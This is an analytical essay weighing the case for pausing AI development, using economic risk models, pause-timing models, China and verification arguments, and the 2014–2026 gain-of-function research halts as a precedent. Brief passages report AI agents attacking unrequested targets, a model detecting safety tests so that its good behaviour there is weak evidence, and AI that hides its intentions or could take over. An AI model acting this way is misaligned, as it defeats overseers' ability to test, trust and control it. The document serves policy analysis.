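The model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) assumes that AI will be developed, that the chance of extinction over the next decade is 1%, and that safety spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending one year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. If a life is valued at $10 million, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP a year on safety. If the risk were 0.1% and nothing else changed, the best amount would be zero. Across 10 million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averages 8.1%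 of GDP, but in a third of them it is zero because the risk is too small or too hard to reduce.

For comparison, Jones notes that the United States gave up about 4% of GDP responding to COVID-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3%. One percent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. In an interview for Stanford's business school, Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". This supports a large safety programme alongside AI development, and supports a halt only if such a programme would leave too much of the risk in place.

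### The cost of waiting

The break-even figures compare AI now with no AI ever, but a pause only postpones the benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) estimates how many lives a delay could lose. About 170,000 people die every day, or 62 million a year. If superintelligence could prevent all these deaths, each year of delay would lead to as many expected deaths as adding 0.8 percentage points to the risk of extinction.

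Bostrom compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. People alive today have about 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone's risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, they could expect to live about 1,400 more years. Launching it immediately would then increase life expectancy as long as the chance that it killed everyone was below 97%, since 1 − 40/1,400 = 0.97. If it added only 20 years to each life, the limit would be 33%.

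The 97% limit depends on valuing a year of life in the distant future as much as one lived next year. With a 3% discount rate, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth only 1.8 times as much as one of 40 years, and the limit falls to about 44%.

Even at a risk far below these limits, waiting can be better than launching at once. In Bostrom's basic model, 2.5% of people die in each year of waiting, while safety research gradually lowers the risk from AI. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives the best delays if research cuts the remaining risk by 10% a year. If the initial risk is 5%, it is best to launch immediately. If it is 20%, a year's research removes about two percentage points of risk, close to the 2.5% of people who die that year, and the best delay is eight months. If it is 50%, the best delay is more than nine years. Discounting at 3% lengthens the delay to 2.6 years for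 a 20% risk and 11.3 years for a 50% risk.

Jones's model can also be used to evaluate a delay. Suppose the risk is 10% today, risk aversion is 2, and AI would raise growth to 10% and halve the death rate. A ten-year pause is then better than going ahead now if it lowers the risk to less than about 5.1%. If AI would bring only faster growth, the pause is better even if it does not lower the risk, because 10% is already above the break-even risk of 4.9% and waiting at least postpones the danger. How much a pause must lower the risk therefore depends on the benefits people expect from AI. Houlden's extension of *The AI Dilemma* also adds pauses to the model, and a correction in August 2025 added some cases in which a pause is the best choice that the original code had missed.

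Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, measures what an AI company's customers would lose from a much shorter delay. Under one policy, all computing power goes to safety research for 7.5 months before development resumes, and customers lose 4.1% of the value of the services they would have received over five years. Under a more cautious policy, they lose 13%. Gan deliberately does not convert these losses into lives or weigh them against the risk.

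One commenter on the LessWrong version of Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* called it a technically correct calculation with "close to zero relevance for policy", because it assumes away most of the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's point of view all things considered, but that it could be part of a more plausible one. In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the paper's position abhorrent in present circumstances. Older people generally have more to gain from an early launch in Bostrom's model, but Haggstrom, who is 58, fears that the race to superintelligence will kill him before he is 65.

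### Future people and discounting

Bostrom counts only people who are alive now. If future generations count too, extinction is a much larger loss, so the break-even risk should fall. It does in Jones's model, provided that AI does not lengthen lives. With risk aversion of 2, giving more weight to the future lowers the break-even risk for a singularity from 7.1% to 3.1%, and it falls to zero as discounting disappears.

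If AI halves the death rate, however, the same change raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because future generations would also live longer and a planner who cares about them values those extra years. But this result assumes that the death rate would never halve without AI. If medicine would halve it anyway in a hundred years, a planner who cared almost equally about every generation would lose little by waiting and would have a strong reason to avoid extinction in the meantime.

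Heavy discounting can also produce strange results. In Growiec and Prettner's central scenario, the planner would accept AI that was certain to kill everyone, provided it did so at least 196 years after taking over. Discounting can also weaken the case for preventing extinction, according to *The Paradox of Doom* (2025). Economists often justify discounting by the chance that people will not be alive to enjoy the future, and the risk of extinction adds to that chance. The more likely people think extinction is, the less weight they give to the future, and the less reason they have to prevent extinction.

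### Who gets the benefits

Adding up everyone's well-being can hide conflicts between people. Jones's formula implies that, with risk aversion of 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only 2.5 times their own annual consumption, and so should accept more risk than the average American for the same percentage gain in consumption. Bostrom likewise expects people who are old, sick or poor to prefer an earlier launch.

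But they would benefit only if the gains reached them. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026) models a household that could lose its income to AI and cannot buy shares in the companies that profit. In one example, the household would permanently give up 1% of its consumption to stop AI, even though a good outcome is more than twice as likely as a bad one. If it could buy those shares and insure itself, it would no longer veto AI that benefits society as a whole. Some opposition to AI may therefore come from doubt about who will receive the benefits, and sharing them more widely could reduce that opposition.

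### Whether "no AI" is available

All the break-even figures assume that somebody can choose the future without AI. Jones told Gilson that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, each reluctant to slow down alone. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find that when the market is large enough, companies race to build human-level AI even though they expect achieving it to leave them worse off. By contrast, *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) finds that, in its model, a leading country may pause out of self-interest if it fears catastrophe enough.

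If a rival would build the same AI anyway, *W*₀ describes a world with the rival's AI and its risks, rather than a safe world with ordinary growth. The break-even figures therefore do not apply to a country that stops alone.

A world without AI still faces other dangers, such as nuclear war, which a safe superintelligence might reduce. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs such dangers against a single risk from launching AI, and finds that humanity could easily be rational to accept a risk of a few percent. Growiec and Prettner reply that the other extinction risks are several orders of magnitude smaller than the risk from AI that nobody has made safe. Ord estimates the total existential risk this century at roughly 17%, with AI accounting for about ten percentage points, which suggests a much smaller gap.

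### An epidemic of limited size

These models are about extinction, so they are a poor guide to an epidemic that kills 100,000 people. Jones treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, because each person's chance of dying is the same, but acknowledges that many people would think extinction is worse. On Jones's approach, AI would offset the extra 1,200 expected deaths a year in the epidemic case by preventing one in 50,000 of the deaths that happen anyway. With Righetti's estimate of 12,000 extra deaths, it would have to prevent about one in 5,000.

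If this were the only danger, even modest medical progress from AI would outweigh it, and premise 3 would fail for the pandemic version of the argument. The comparison leaves out the economic damage from an epidemic. It also rests on the assumption that medical progress requires accepting the epidemic, although DNA screening might prevent many of the deaths without slowing the research.

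## Whether a pause would lower the risk

A high risk from AI is a reason to pause only if pausing would reduce it. For a pause to be justified, the reduction in the chance of disaster, multiplied by the harm it would cause, has to exceed the value of the benefits lost by pausing.

If the chance of extinction is 5% and a pause would cut it to 4%, the pause would save 80 million lives in expectation (0.01 × 8 billion people). But people would also die during the delay whom AI could have saved. On Bostrom's most optimistic assumption, AI would prevent all the 62 million deaths that occur each year, so the pause would save more lives than it loses if it postpones AI by less than about 15 months. If AI would prevent only a tenth of those deaths, the pause could last almost 13 years.

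Now suppose the chance is 10% and a pause would leave it at 10%. The danger is twice as large as in the first case, but the pause would at most postpone the disaster, and it would also delay AI's benefits. That is worthwhile only if 10% is above the break-even risk, meaning that people would be better off without the technology, and then a permanent ban would be better still. Anyone who argues for a pause from the 10% figure therefore has to explain what would happen during the pause to lower the risk.

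### What the extra time is for

Campaigners first called for a pause in 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, argues that a pause made little sense then because researchers could not have done much with the time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone in a significant way. He compares studying them for signs of misalignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he thinks an extra year or two of alignment work, before AI reaches critical levels of capability, could "greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

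Two developments changed Amodei's mind. Since about the summer of 2026, AI has been speeding up its own development. In an incident involving the company Hugging Face, a swarm of OpenAI's agents also attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack. Amodei worries that within six to twelve months, a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the entire internet and perhaps do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

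The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that favours a pause, doubts that a year or two would be enough. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development, even if AI helps with the safety research. The two views are partly compatible, because a year or two could remove a large part of the risk and still leave more than most people would accept.

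A pause would also give legislators time. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei describes political institutions as slow compared with AI, which in four years went from barely writing a coherent line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. In the summer of 2026, 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies signed a letter, reproduced by thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, stating that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to slow AI development deliberately. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. If they are right that the tools are missing, part of any early pause would be spent developing ways to enforce it.

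The third use of the time is to build defences. The host of the blog Noahpinion, introducing *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, by Fist and Khan, sees a substantial chance that AI will kill most people within a decade or two by designing "superviruses". He suggests that slower development could allow time to improve security around biological laboratories. But Fist and Khan, who work at the Institute for Progress, a think tank, write with colleagues in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that they are not certain the benefits of slowing down outweigh the drawbacks. They propose measures that would be useful either way, such as technology that helps society withstand and recover from disruption by AI. If governments can build these defences without a pause, a pause helps only by giving them more time to do so before stronger models arrive.

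### What a pause leaves in place

Most proposals would stop companies from training more capable models and leave existing ones in use. Luisa Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, stresses that people could go on using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini as they do now, and that today's models alone could transform science and medicine. People would therefore give up much less under a pause, but the same models would remain available to somebody planning an attack. A pause could keep the chance of an AI-enabled pandemic from rising with each new generation of models, but it would not return that chance to what it was before the current generation, and nobody can recall a model that people have already downloaded.

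Misuse could even increase during a pause, because people could learn to use existing AI models more effectively. Many beginners in the 2025 laboratory trial used their models poorly.

A pause would also affect the people defending against attacks. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) expects AI systems to be among the best tools for protecting people from AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. If better models would speed up vaccine development, a pause could make an epidemic less likely but deadlier. In Righetti's model, a future AI model has a 1.0% yearly chance of leading to an epidemic that kills about 1.4 million people, or 14,000 expected deaths a year. Suppose a pause lowers the chance to 0.8% but delays medical advances that would have cut the death toll by a quarter. The pause would then raise expected deaths from 10,500 to 11,200 a year.

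Those last two inputs are invented, and different values could easily reverse the result. The result also depends heavily on what the pause covers. If it stops only the largest general-purpose models, biologists can keep using existing models and developing specialised ones, and the pause delays only defences that need more powerful models.

### A pause in which nobody learns anything

Gan's *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* models how the timing of a pause affects the risk from loss of control, not misuse. The model runs from when AI fully automates software engineering to when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. In the model, development at full speed takes 18 months between these points and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Gan takes both figures from the AI Futures Project and describes them as judgements, not estimates.

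In the model, danger comes from two sources. State hazard is the danger of having a model of a given capability in use, and it builds up with every month that passes. Step hazard is the danger of advancing to a stronger model, and it depends on how large the advance is. A pause stops the advances, but the existing model stays in use, so state hazard continues. Safety research reduces both. At any moment the hazard is

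(state hazard + step hazard) × e^(−*S*),

where *S* is the stock of safety knowledge. If the hazards over the whole period add up to *H*, the chance of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−*H*). A 75% chance corresponds to an *H* of 1.386.

If safety research works as well as the AI Futures Project's judgements imply, each month of it at the usual level of effort reduces all later hazard by 8.3%. On that assumption, a 12-month pause at the start, with computing power moved from capability research to safety, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 15%. If half of what is learned no longer applies by the time the most capable models arrive, the chance falls only to about 31%.

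Gan also considers a pause in which safety research achieves nothing. A 12-month pause at the start still lowers the chance of catastrophe by 4.72 percentage points, to about 70.3%, because computing power keeps growing. It doubles every six months in the model, so after a year the company has four times as much and can do research twice as fast. The company then finishes the remaining development in about 11 months instead of 18, and so spends less time with each of the dangerous later models. Waiting adds only 0.028 to *H*, because the first model is not very dangerous, and the faster development afterwards removes 0.201, so *H* falls to 1.213.

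A later pause can raise the risk because the company spends the year with a more dangerous model. In this scenario, any 12-month pause that begins after month 12.8 raises the overall risk. One that begins in month 15 raises the chance of catastrophe by 7.7 percentage points. By then the AI is about halfway to its final capability and, at full speed, would reach it in only three more months.

The fall of 4.72 points depends on the very high starting risk. If we scale the hazards down so that the chance without a pause is 10%, the same pause lowers it to about 8.8%. With productive safety research, a year's pause would lower it to about 1%. The benefit could therefore be about one percentage point or about nine, depending on how productive safety research is. Gan notes that nobody has measured this.

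### Accumulated computing power

In Gan's example, the pause helps only because computing power builds up during it. Critics usually treat that build-up as an argument against pausing. The AI Futures Project has warned that chips left unused under an international agreement could lead to very rapid progress once the agreement ended.

The disagreement comes from Gan's assumption that advancing from one level of capability to the next is equally dangerous at any speed. Gan acknowledges that if faster advances are disproportionately dangerous, catching up after a pause could add risk. A company that fits 18 months of development into 11 has less time to test each model and notice when something is wrong, so the assumption probably makes a pause look better than it is. A government could avoid the rush by also stopping the growth of computing power, but in the version of the model without useful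 safety research, that would also remove the pause's benefit.

Gan's model also implies that slowing AI development without stopping it can raise the risk of catastrophe. In one example, a rule limits capability research to 7.7% of a company's computing power and reserves 25% for safety, so development takes 30 months instead of 18. If safety research is useless, the rule raises the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because the company spends longer with every dangerous model. If research is as productive as the AI Futures Project assumes, the rule lowers the chance by 58.6 points. The benefit of a slowdown therefore depends even more than that of an early pause on researchers using the time well.

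The model only partly supports Amodei's view that a pause is more useful once there are better models to study. Pausing at the start is still best even if safety research becomes three times as productive over the period. Waiting helps noticeably only if half of the early knowledge also becomes obsolete, in which case the best time to begin is around month nine. But the model starts with AI that can already automate software engineering, so its results don't count against his claim that 2023 was too early.

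### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei favours what he and others call pacing, which means deliberately slowing progress without halting it. His September essay proposes three steps: placing independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating among companies in democratic countries, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. In the second essay, published on 30 November, he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes AI can be built safely.

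He also rejects comparing AI development to a dice roll with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. This is a fair criticism of how people quote the 10%, and it also explains how a pause could lower the risk. But if careful development can make the risk "very small", as Amodei believes, halting development would reduce it little further. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he believes Anthropic can do this, or why it would notice in time if it could not.

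The second essay came with an example of a single company pacing itself. Anthropic had postponed the initial stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, Amodei said that no particular incident prompted the decision and that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety. He called six weeks "substantial" because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company is moving technical staff to safety work and setting up computers that better protect its models from theft. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models.

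The AI Futures Project estimates that the training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, although Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues. The company will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. The group expects that keeping to this throughout the period of rapid progress would delay AI that can fully automate AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months.

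These figures measure lost time, not the change in risk. Six weeks of security work could prevent the theft of a dangerous model, which might matter more than a three-day delay. However, Anthropic's decision is a poor test of premise 4 because it hardly slows AI down. Outsiders also cannot check it. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the personal blog Tech Trenches, points out that only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start, and only Anthropic will know when it actually starts. The post adds that the company had already told investors in October about a delay of more than a month.

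Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, wants a complete stop. He had compared the September proposal to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait, he changed the lower speed to 85.

A longer stop would not help if the company ignored what it learned. Rodriguez describes how OpenAI paused its biggest training run for a few weeks in 2026, after finding that its Astra model was extremely good at hacking. About half the time, Astra detected that it was in a safety test, so its good behaviour was weak evidence that it was safe. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez blames competition, since every week of waiting gives rivals a chance to win over customers, investors and researchers.

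### If China does not stop

In Congress, the most common objection to a pause is that other countries would keep developing AI. On 8 October 2026, two members of the House of Representatives, the Republican Brett Guthrie of Kentucky and the Democrat Ted Lieu of California, said at a technology conference that slowing AI was not an option. MeriTalk, a government technology news site, reported that Guthrie said "China's not going to stop" and thought a global pause would be difficult to enforce and could leave the United States behind.

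Guthrie also opposed doing nothing, and urged Congress to focus on specific dangers such as cyberattacks and bioterrorism. Both men support a "kill switch", a requirement that developers keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut down dangerous systems. This could stop a system caught misbehaving, but it would not help against one that hides its intentions, or take back advice a model has already given to a terrorist.

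If China built the same AI a few months later with no better safeguards, an American pause could leave a 10% risk at about 10%, as in the second case above. It could also reduce American influence over the result. The objection therefore depends on how long the American lead would last.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind American ones, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not follow them. Chinese companies train their models on the outputs of American models (distillation), save computing power by copying methods that American companies have already proved, and can also benefit from theft. If American companies stopped advancing, there would be less to copy. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) gives this as a reason to start with domestic rules, since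 slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones. According to Gan, the AI Futures Project puts the American lead at four to eight months but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American AI stopped advancing.

ChinaTalk concludes that limits on American companies' computing power or research methods would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it. If American companies instead held back finished models for six months, Chinese companies would go about six months without new American models to learn from, and the gap might hardly change. This answers Guthrie well for a modest slowdown, but it does not cover a complete stop of several years, which would last longer than any of these estimates.

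That is a difficulty for the AI Futures Project, which thinks several years are necessary. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies move computing power from capability research to safety work and serving customers. They estimate a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay the fastest phase of AI progress by a year. They think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments to use that year to set up something more durable.

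### A domestic freeze or an agreement

Some advocates want the United States to stop first. Lifland proposes that it pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that it is serious. It would then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing the lead. Representative Greg Casar, who has a bill with Sanders to ban superintelligence, argues in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) for going further than Amodei's plan, because he believes AI too powerful for humans to control should be illegal.

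Others want the agreement first, because the China objection is much weaker against a pause that also binds China. thezvi would like Amodei to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that included every relevant party. If he would not, he would have to defend his opposition without the China objection, and his remaining reasons are the benefits a pause would forgo and his confidence that AI can be developed safely.

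Verification is the main technical problem with an agreement. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a pact between two rival powers in which either could secretly continue AI development. Each country cooperates as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than it gains from the pact. But computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a cheating country needs less time to reach the frontier at which development was frozen, and its rival has less time to detect the cheating and respond. In one example, cooperation is sustainable only until month 18.9.

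The number comes from a single set of assumptions, but the mechanism is a serious problem for a pause meant to last many years. Governments could extend the pause by improving their monitoring or by also limiting the growth of computing power. Limiting that growth would also reduce the danger of a rush when the pause ended.

The politics look even harder. In the AI Futures Project's "Plan A", the United States and China jointly pause frontier research for a couple of years. Semafor's *A new plan emerges for AI apocalypse avoidance* finds the plan much less hostile to AI than its critics suggest, but compares it to a fairy tale in which world leaders set aside politics and greed. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, writes that President Trump responded to Amodei's first essay by saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that the Chinese side dismissed it as a "Cold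 War playbook". Amodei's second essay mentions a smaller form of cooperation between the two governments, a hotline for reporting AI incidents. The hotline could help build trust, but it does not verify that anyone has stopped training models.

A domestic freeze that failed to produce an agreement would shorten the American lead. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, thinks that halting AI progress and resuming later in a worse position would be a blunder. That depends on how long it takes to make superintelligence safe. If a few months' head start is enough, losing it to a failed negotiation could raise the risk. If safety would take many years, as Lifland believes, the lead would be too short anyway, and even a modest chance of an agreement might justify the gamble.

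## When governments halted research over pandemic risk

Governments have halted some research because it might start a pandemic. The United States stopped new funding for certain virus experiments in October 2014, and in July 2026 it banned federal funding for a much wider range. Within months of the 2014 halt, scientists had published estimates of the danger that differed by a factor of more than 30 million. Nobody had shown that such an experiment had ever caused an outbreak. Supporters of an AI pause can therefore cite a case where officials acted on a small and disputed probability.

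### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Scientists had tried halting some of their own research in the 1970s, soon after they learned to join DNA from different species. The biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues had no estimate of the risk when they published a letter in July 1974 asking researchers everywhere to put off the experiments that most worried the group, such as giving bacteria new toxins or resistance to antibiotics.

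The moratorium lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 140 people, mostly biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed to replace it with rules that required stricter containment for experiments that might be more dangerous. A few experiments would still have to wait. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned these rules into guidelines for its grant holders in 1976. It relaxed them over the following years, as experience suggested that most of the work was safer than people had feared.

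### The funding pause of 2014

Gain-of-function research here means making a pathogen more transmissible or more harmful, usually to learn how it might evolve. The dispute began in late 2011, after two teams made a deadly bird flu virus spread between mammals. Epstein (2025) recounts in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that 39 researchers agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days, extended the pause, and ended it themselves after a year. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson objected that funders, governments and international organisations had no say in that decision, according to *Reconsidering the need for gain-of-function research on enhanced potential pandemic pathogens*.

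In 2014 there was a series of accidents at U.S. government laboratories, involving anthrax, smallpox and bird flu. None involved an enhanced virus, but they showed that even the best laboratories make mistakes. That October the U.S. Government (2014) responded by stopping new funding for experiments that it could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. Agency heads could make exceptions for urgent work. The pause would end once the government adopted a new policy, which it expected to take less than a year.

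In an FAQ that November, the U.S. Government (2014) reported that NIH had identified 18 projects that might fall under the pause. NIH was then funding more than 250 projects on these viruses, so the pause affected at most 7% of them.

### Estimates 30 million times apart

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), the epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch and the biosecurity specialist Thomas Inglesby defended the pause by estimating the risk of an accidental pandemic. They started from four accidental infections in about 2,044 laboratory-years, or 0.2% a year for each laboratory. They put the chance that such an infection would spread around the world at 5% to 60%. A year of this work in one laboratory would then have a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of starting a pandemic.

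They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's seven billion people and kill 1% to 60% of those infected. Their expected death toll was 2,000 to 1.4 million for each laboratory-year. (The article gives two million as the smallest number of deaths in a pandemic, but its inputs imply about 17 million, which also fits the expected toll of 2,000.)

Ron Fouchier, a virologist who does such research in Rotterdam, replied that these figures ignored his laboratory's precautions. In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets*, he pointed out that none of the recorded infections involved a virus, and put the risk below one infection per 70,000 person-years. He divided this by ten for sealed equipment and training, and reduced it further for vaccination and antiviral drugs. He then divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would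 shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by two because the virus was not adapted to humans. Together, these adjustments lower the estimated risk by a factor of almost three million.

| For one laboratory-year | Lipsitch and Inglesby | Fouchier |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an accidental infection | 0.2% | Below 1 in a million |
| Chance that it spreads | 5% to 60% | 0.00025% to 0.003% |
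| Chance of both | 0.01% to 0.1% | Below 1 in 33 billion |
| Expected deaths | 2,000 to 1.4 million | Below 0.04 |

The 0.04 in the table is Fouchier's probability multiplied by the 1.4 billion deaths in Lipsitch and Inglesby's worst pandemic. Fouchier did not calculate expected deaths himself. Even on the assumption of that pandemic, which he considered unrealistic, the expected toll from his laboratory would be about one death every 24 years.

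In *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"*, Lipsitch and Inglesby (2015) called Fouchier's factors of ten and 100 arbitrary because he had no data for them. They also said he had counted some precautions twice, because many of the workers in the historical record had already had vaccines and prompt treatment. In three recent accidents at a federal agency, staff had sent dangerous material out of a secure laboratory believing it was harmless, so the precautions there could not protect people in the laboratory that received it.

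Their most general objection was that a very low estimate is only as reliable as the model behind it. If there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's model is wrong and that the true risk is 0.01% a year, the low end of the other estimate, then the overall risk is at least one in a million a year. That is more than 30,000 times his figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of error. The same reasoning applies to anyone who puts the risk from AI at practically zero, but it does not support any particular high number, and Lipsitch and Inglesby's own range covers a factor of 700.

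### How the pause ended

The government commissioned a risk-benefit assessment from Gryphon Scientific, a private contractor, which delivered it in April 2016. According to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, the assessment put the yearly chance that an accident in this research would cause a pandemic at 0.002% to 0.1% for the United States. That range covers every American laboratory doing the work, so it implies a lower risk for each one than Lipsitch and Inglesby had estimated. But dividing even the lowest figure equally among ten laboratories would still give each a risk more than 60,000 times what Fouchier had estimated for his own.

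Gryphon also estimated that an escaped natural influenza virus could kill between four million and 80 million people. If an enhanced virus killed as many, Gryphon's figures would imply between 80 and 80,000 expected deaths a year. The estimates for AI-enabled epidemics, from 1,200 to 12,000 extra deaths a year, fall within this range. The pandemic argument for an AI pause therefore concerns an expected loss of about the same size as the one officials faced in biology research.

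The assessment led to a review process rather than a numerical limit on risk. NIH's *Notice Announcing the Removal of the Funding Pause for Gain-of-Function Research Projects* (2017) ended the pause on 19 December 2017, after more than three years, because the health department had adopted this process. Reviewers would consider eight criteria, including whether the potential benefits justified the risks and whether a safer method could answer the same question. Lipsitch called this "a small step forward" in CIDRAP's *Feds lift gain-of-function research pause, offer guidance*. Inglesby would have preferred to see the process working before the pause ended.

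Reviewers examined only four projects in seven years. They approved two with changes, allowed only the less risky parts of a third and rejected the fourth. *Proposed Changes to U.S. Policy on Potential Pandemic Pathogen Oversight and Implementation* adds that the department reportedly approved experiments without telling the public. Yet when researchers asked biosafety staff whether their institutions did work that might create such pathogens, 63 of 361 said yes. Epstein concludes that either the staff misunderstood the definition or most of the work was escaping review, and finds neither reassuring.

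### The ban of 2026

President Trump's Executive Order 14292 of May 2025 suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research and ordered a stricter policy. That July, NIH suspended 40 projects. Reason (2025) reported that even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list, because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed minimal risk to the public. About half the projects concerned tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网).

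The new policy, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), followed in July 2026. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and has a substantial risk of producing any of seven results, such as making a pathogen more transmissible. It applies to all pathogens rather than a specific list. An independent body must review borderline projects, and violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) justifies the ban by saying that such research can significantly endanger American lives. Infectious disease experts quoted in Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) fear that the policy will leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

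The ban exempts purely computational research, including the use of software to design a new pathogen, unless a country or organisation on a list of security concerns takes part. It applies once a proposal includes plans to make the pathogen. The 2014 pause also left out computer modelling. CRS's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing from Congress's research service, points out that an AI-generated design may not work and that somebody still has to build and test it. The government chose not to ban the software, although it was willing to ban this laboratory work outright. Officials still see risks in AI design, and the White House is to convene a group to monitor it.

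### How well the comparison fits AI

An AI pause would in one respect be easier to define than either American halt. If the pause set a limit on computing power, such as the 10^24 operations in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, a company could determine before training whether it would exceed the limit. Biologists, however, have argued for years over what counts as gain-of-function research. At a 2021 hearing, Senator Rand Paul insisted that NIH had funded such research in Wuhan, and Anthony Fauci, a senior health official, insisted that it had not. Epstein attributes this dispute to the two men using the term differently.

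A precise limit on computing power can still miss dangerous models. Computing power measures the size of a training run, not what the model can do, and better methods could produce a dangerous model below the limit. Biosecurity officials faced a similar choice and moved from lists of viruses to definitions based on risk, which cover more of the dangerous work but are harder to apply. Lipsitch has long wanted stricter oversight, but according to 虎嗅网 he thinks the 2026 policy could prove too lax or too strict.

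A larger difference is who funds the work. Officials could halt the virus experiments by refusing to pay for them. Even the 2026 policy does not stop privately funded work, and the U.S. Government acknowledges that stopping it would take a new statute. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so withholding grants would hardly slow it. Congress would probably have to pass a law to halt it, and CRS reports that Congress has not enacted any law that gives the government broad powers over AI.

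The halts in biology also gave up much less than a halt to AI would. In 2014 scientists could continue with vaccines, surveillance and nearly all other research on the same viruses. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that stopping an experiment loses only what it would have achieved beyond the next-best use of the same money and staff. Applying their method to AI would mean comparing stronger general-purpose models with what people could achieve by putting the same resources into existing models and specialised ones. The loss from a pause would then be smaller than the whole value of AI, but probably still far larger than the loss from pausing 18 projects, because one frontier model can serve medicine, software and many other fields.

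Neither American policy stopped work abroad. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* assumes that three-quarters of the relevant research is done outside the United States. An American halt would still remove up to a quarter of the risk, because each laboratory adds its own chance of an accident. But halting AI in one country might remove almost none of the risk if a rival carried on.

The halts also had different conditions for ending. Berg and his colleagues were waiting for a conference. The 2014 pause lasted three times as long as planned and ended when the government adopted a policy. The 2026 ban has no end date, but officials must review it at least every four years. Like the 2014 pause, an AI pause could end when a government adopts safety rules, but the rules might not work. If it ended only when researchers had shown that superintelligence was safe, it could last for decades,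 because there is no agreement on what would show that.

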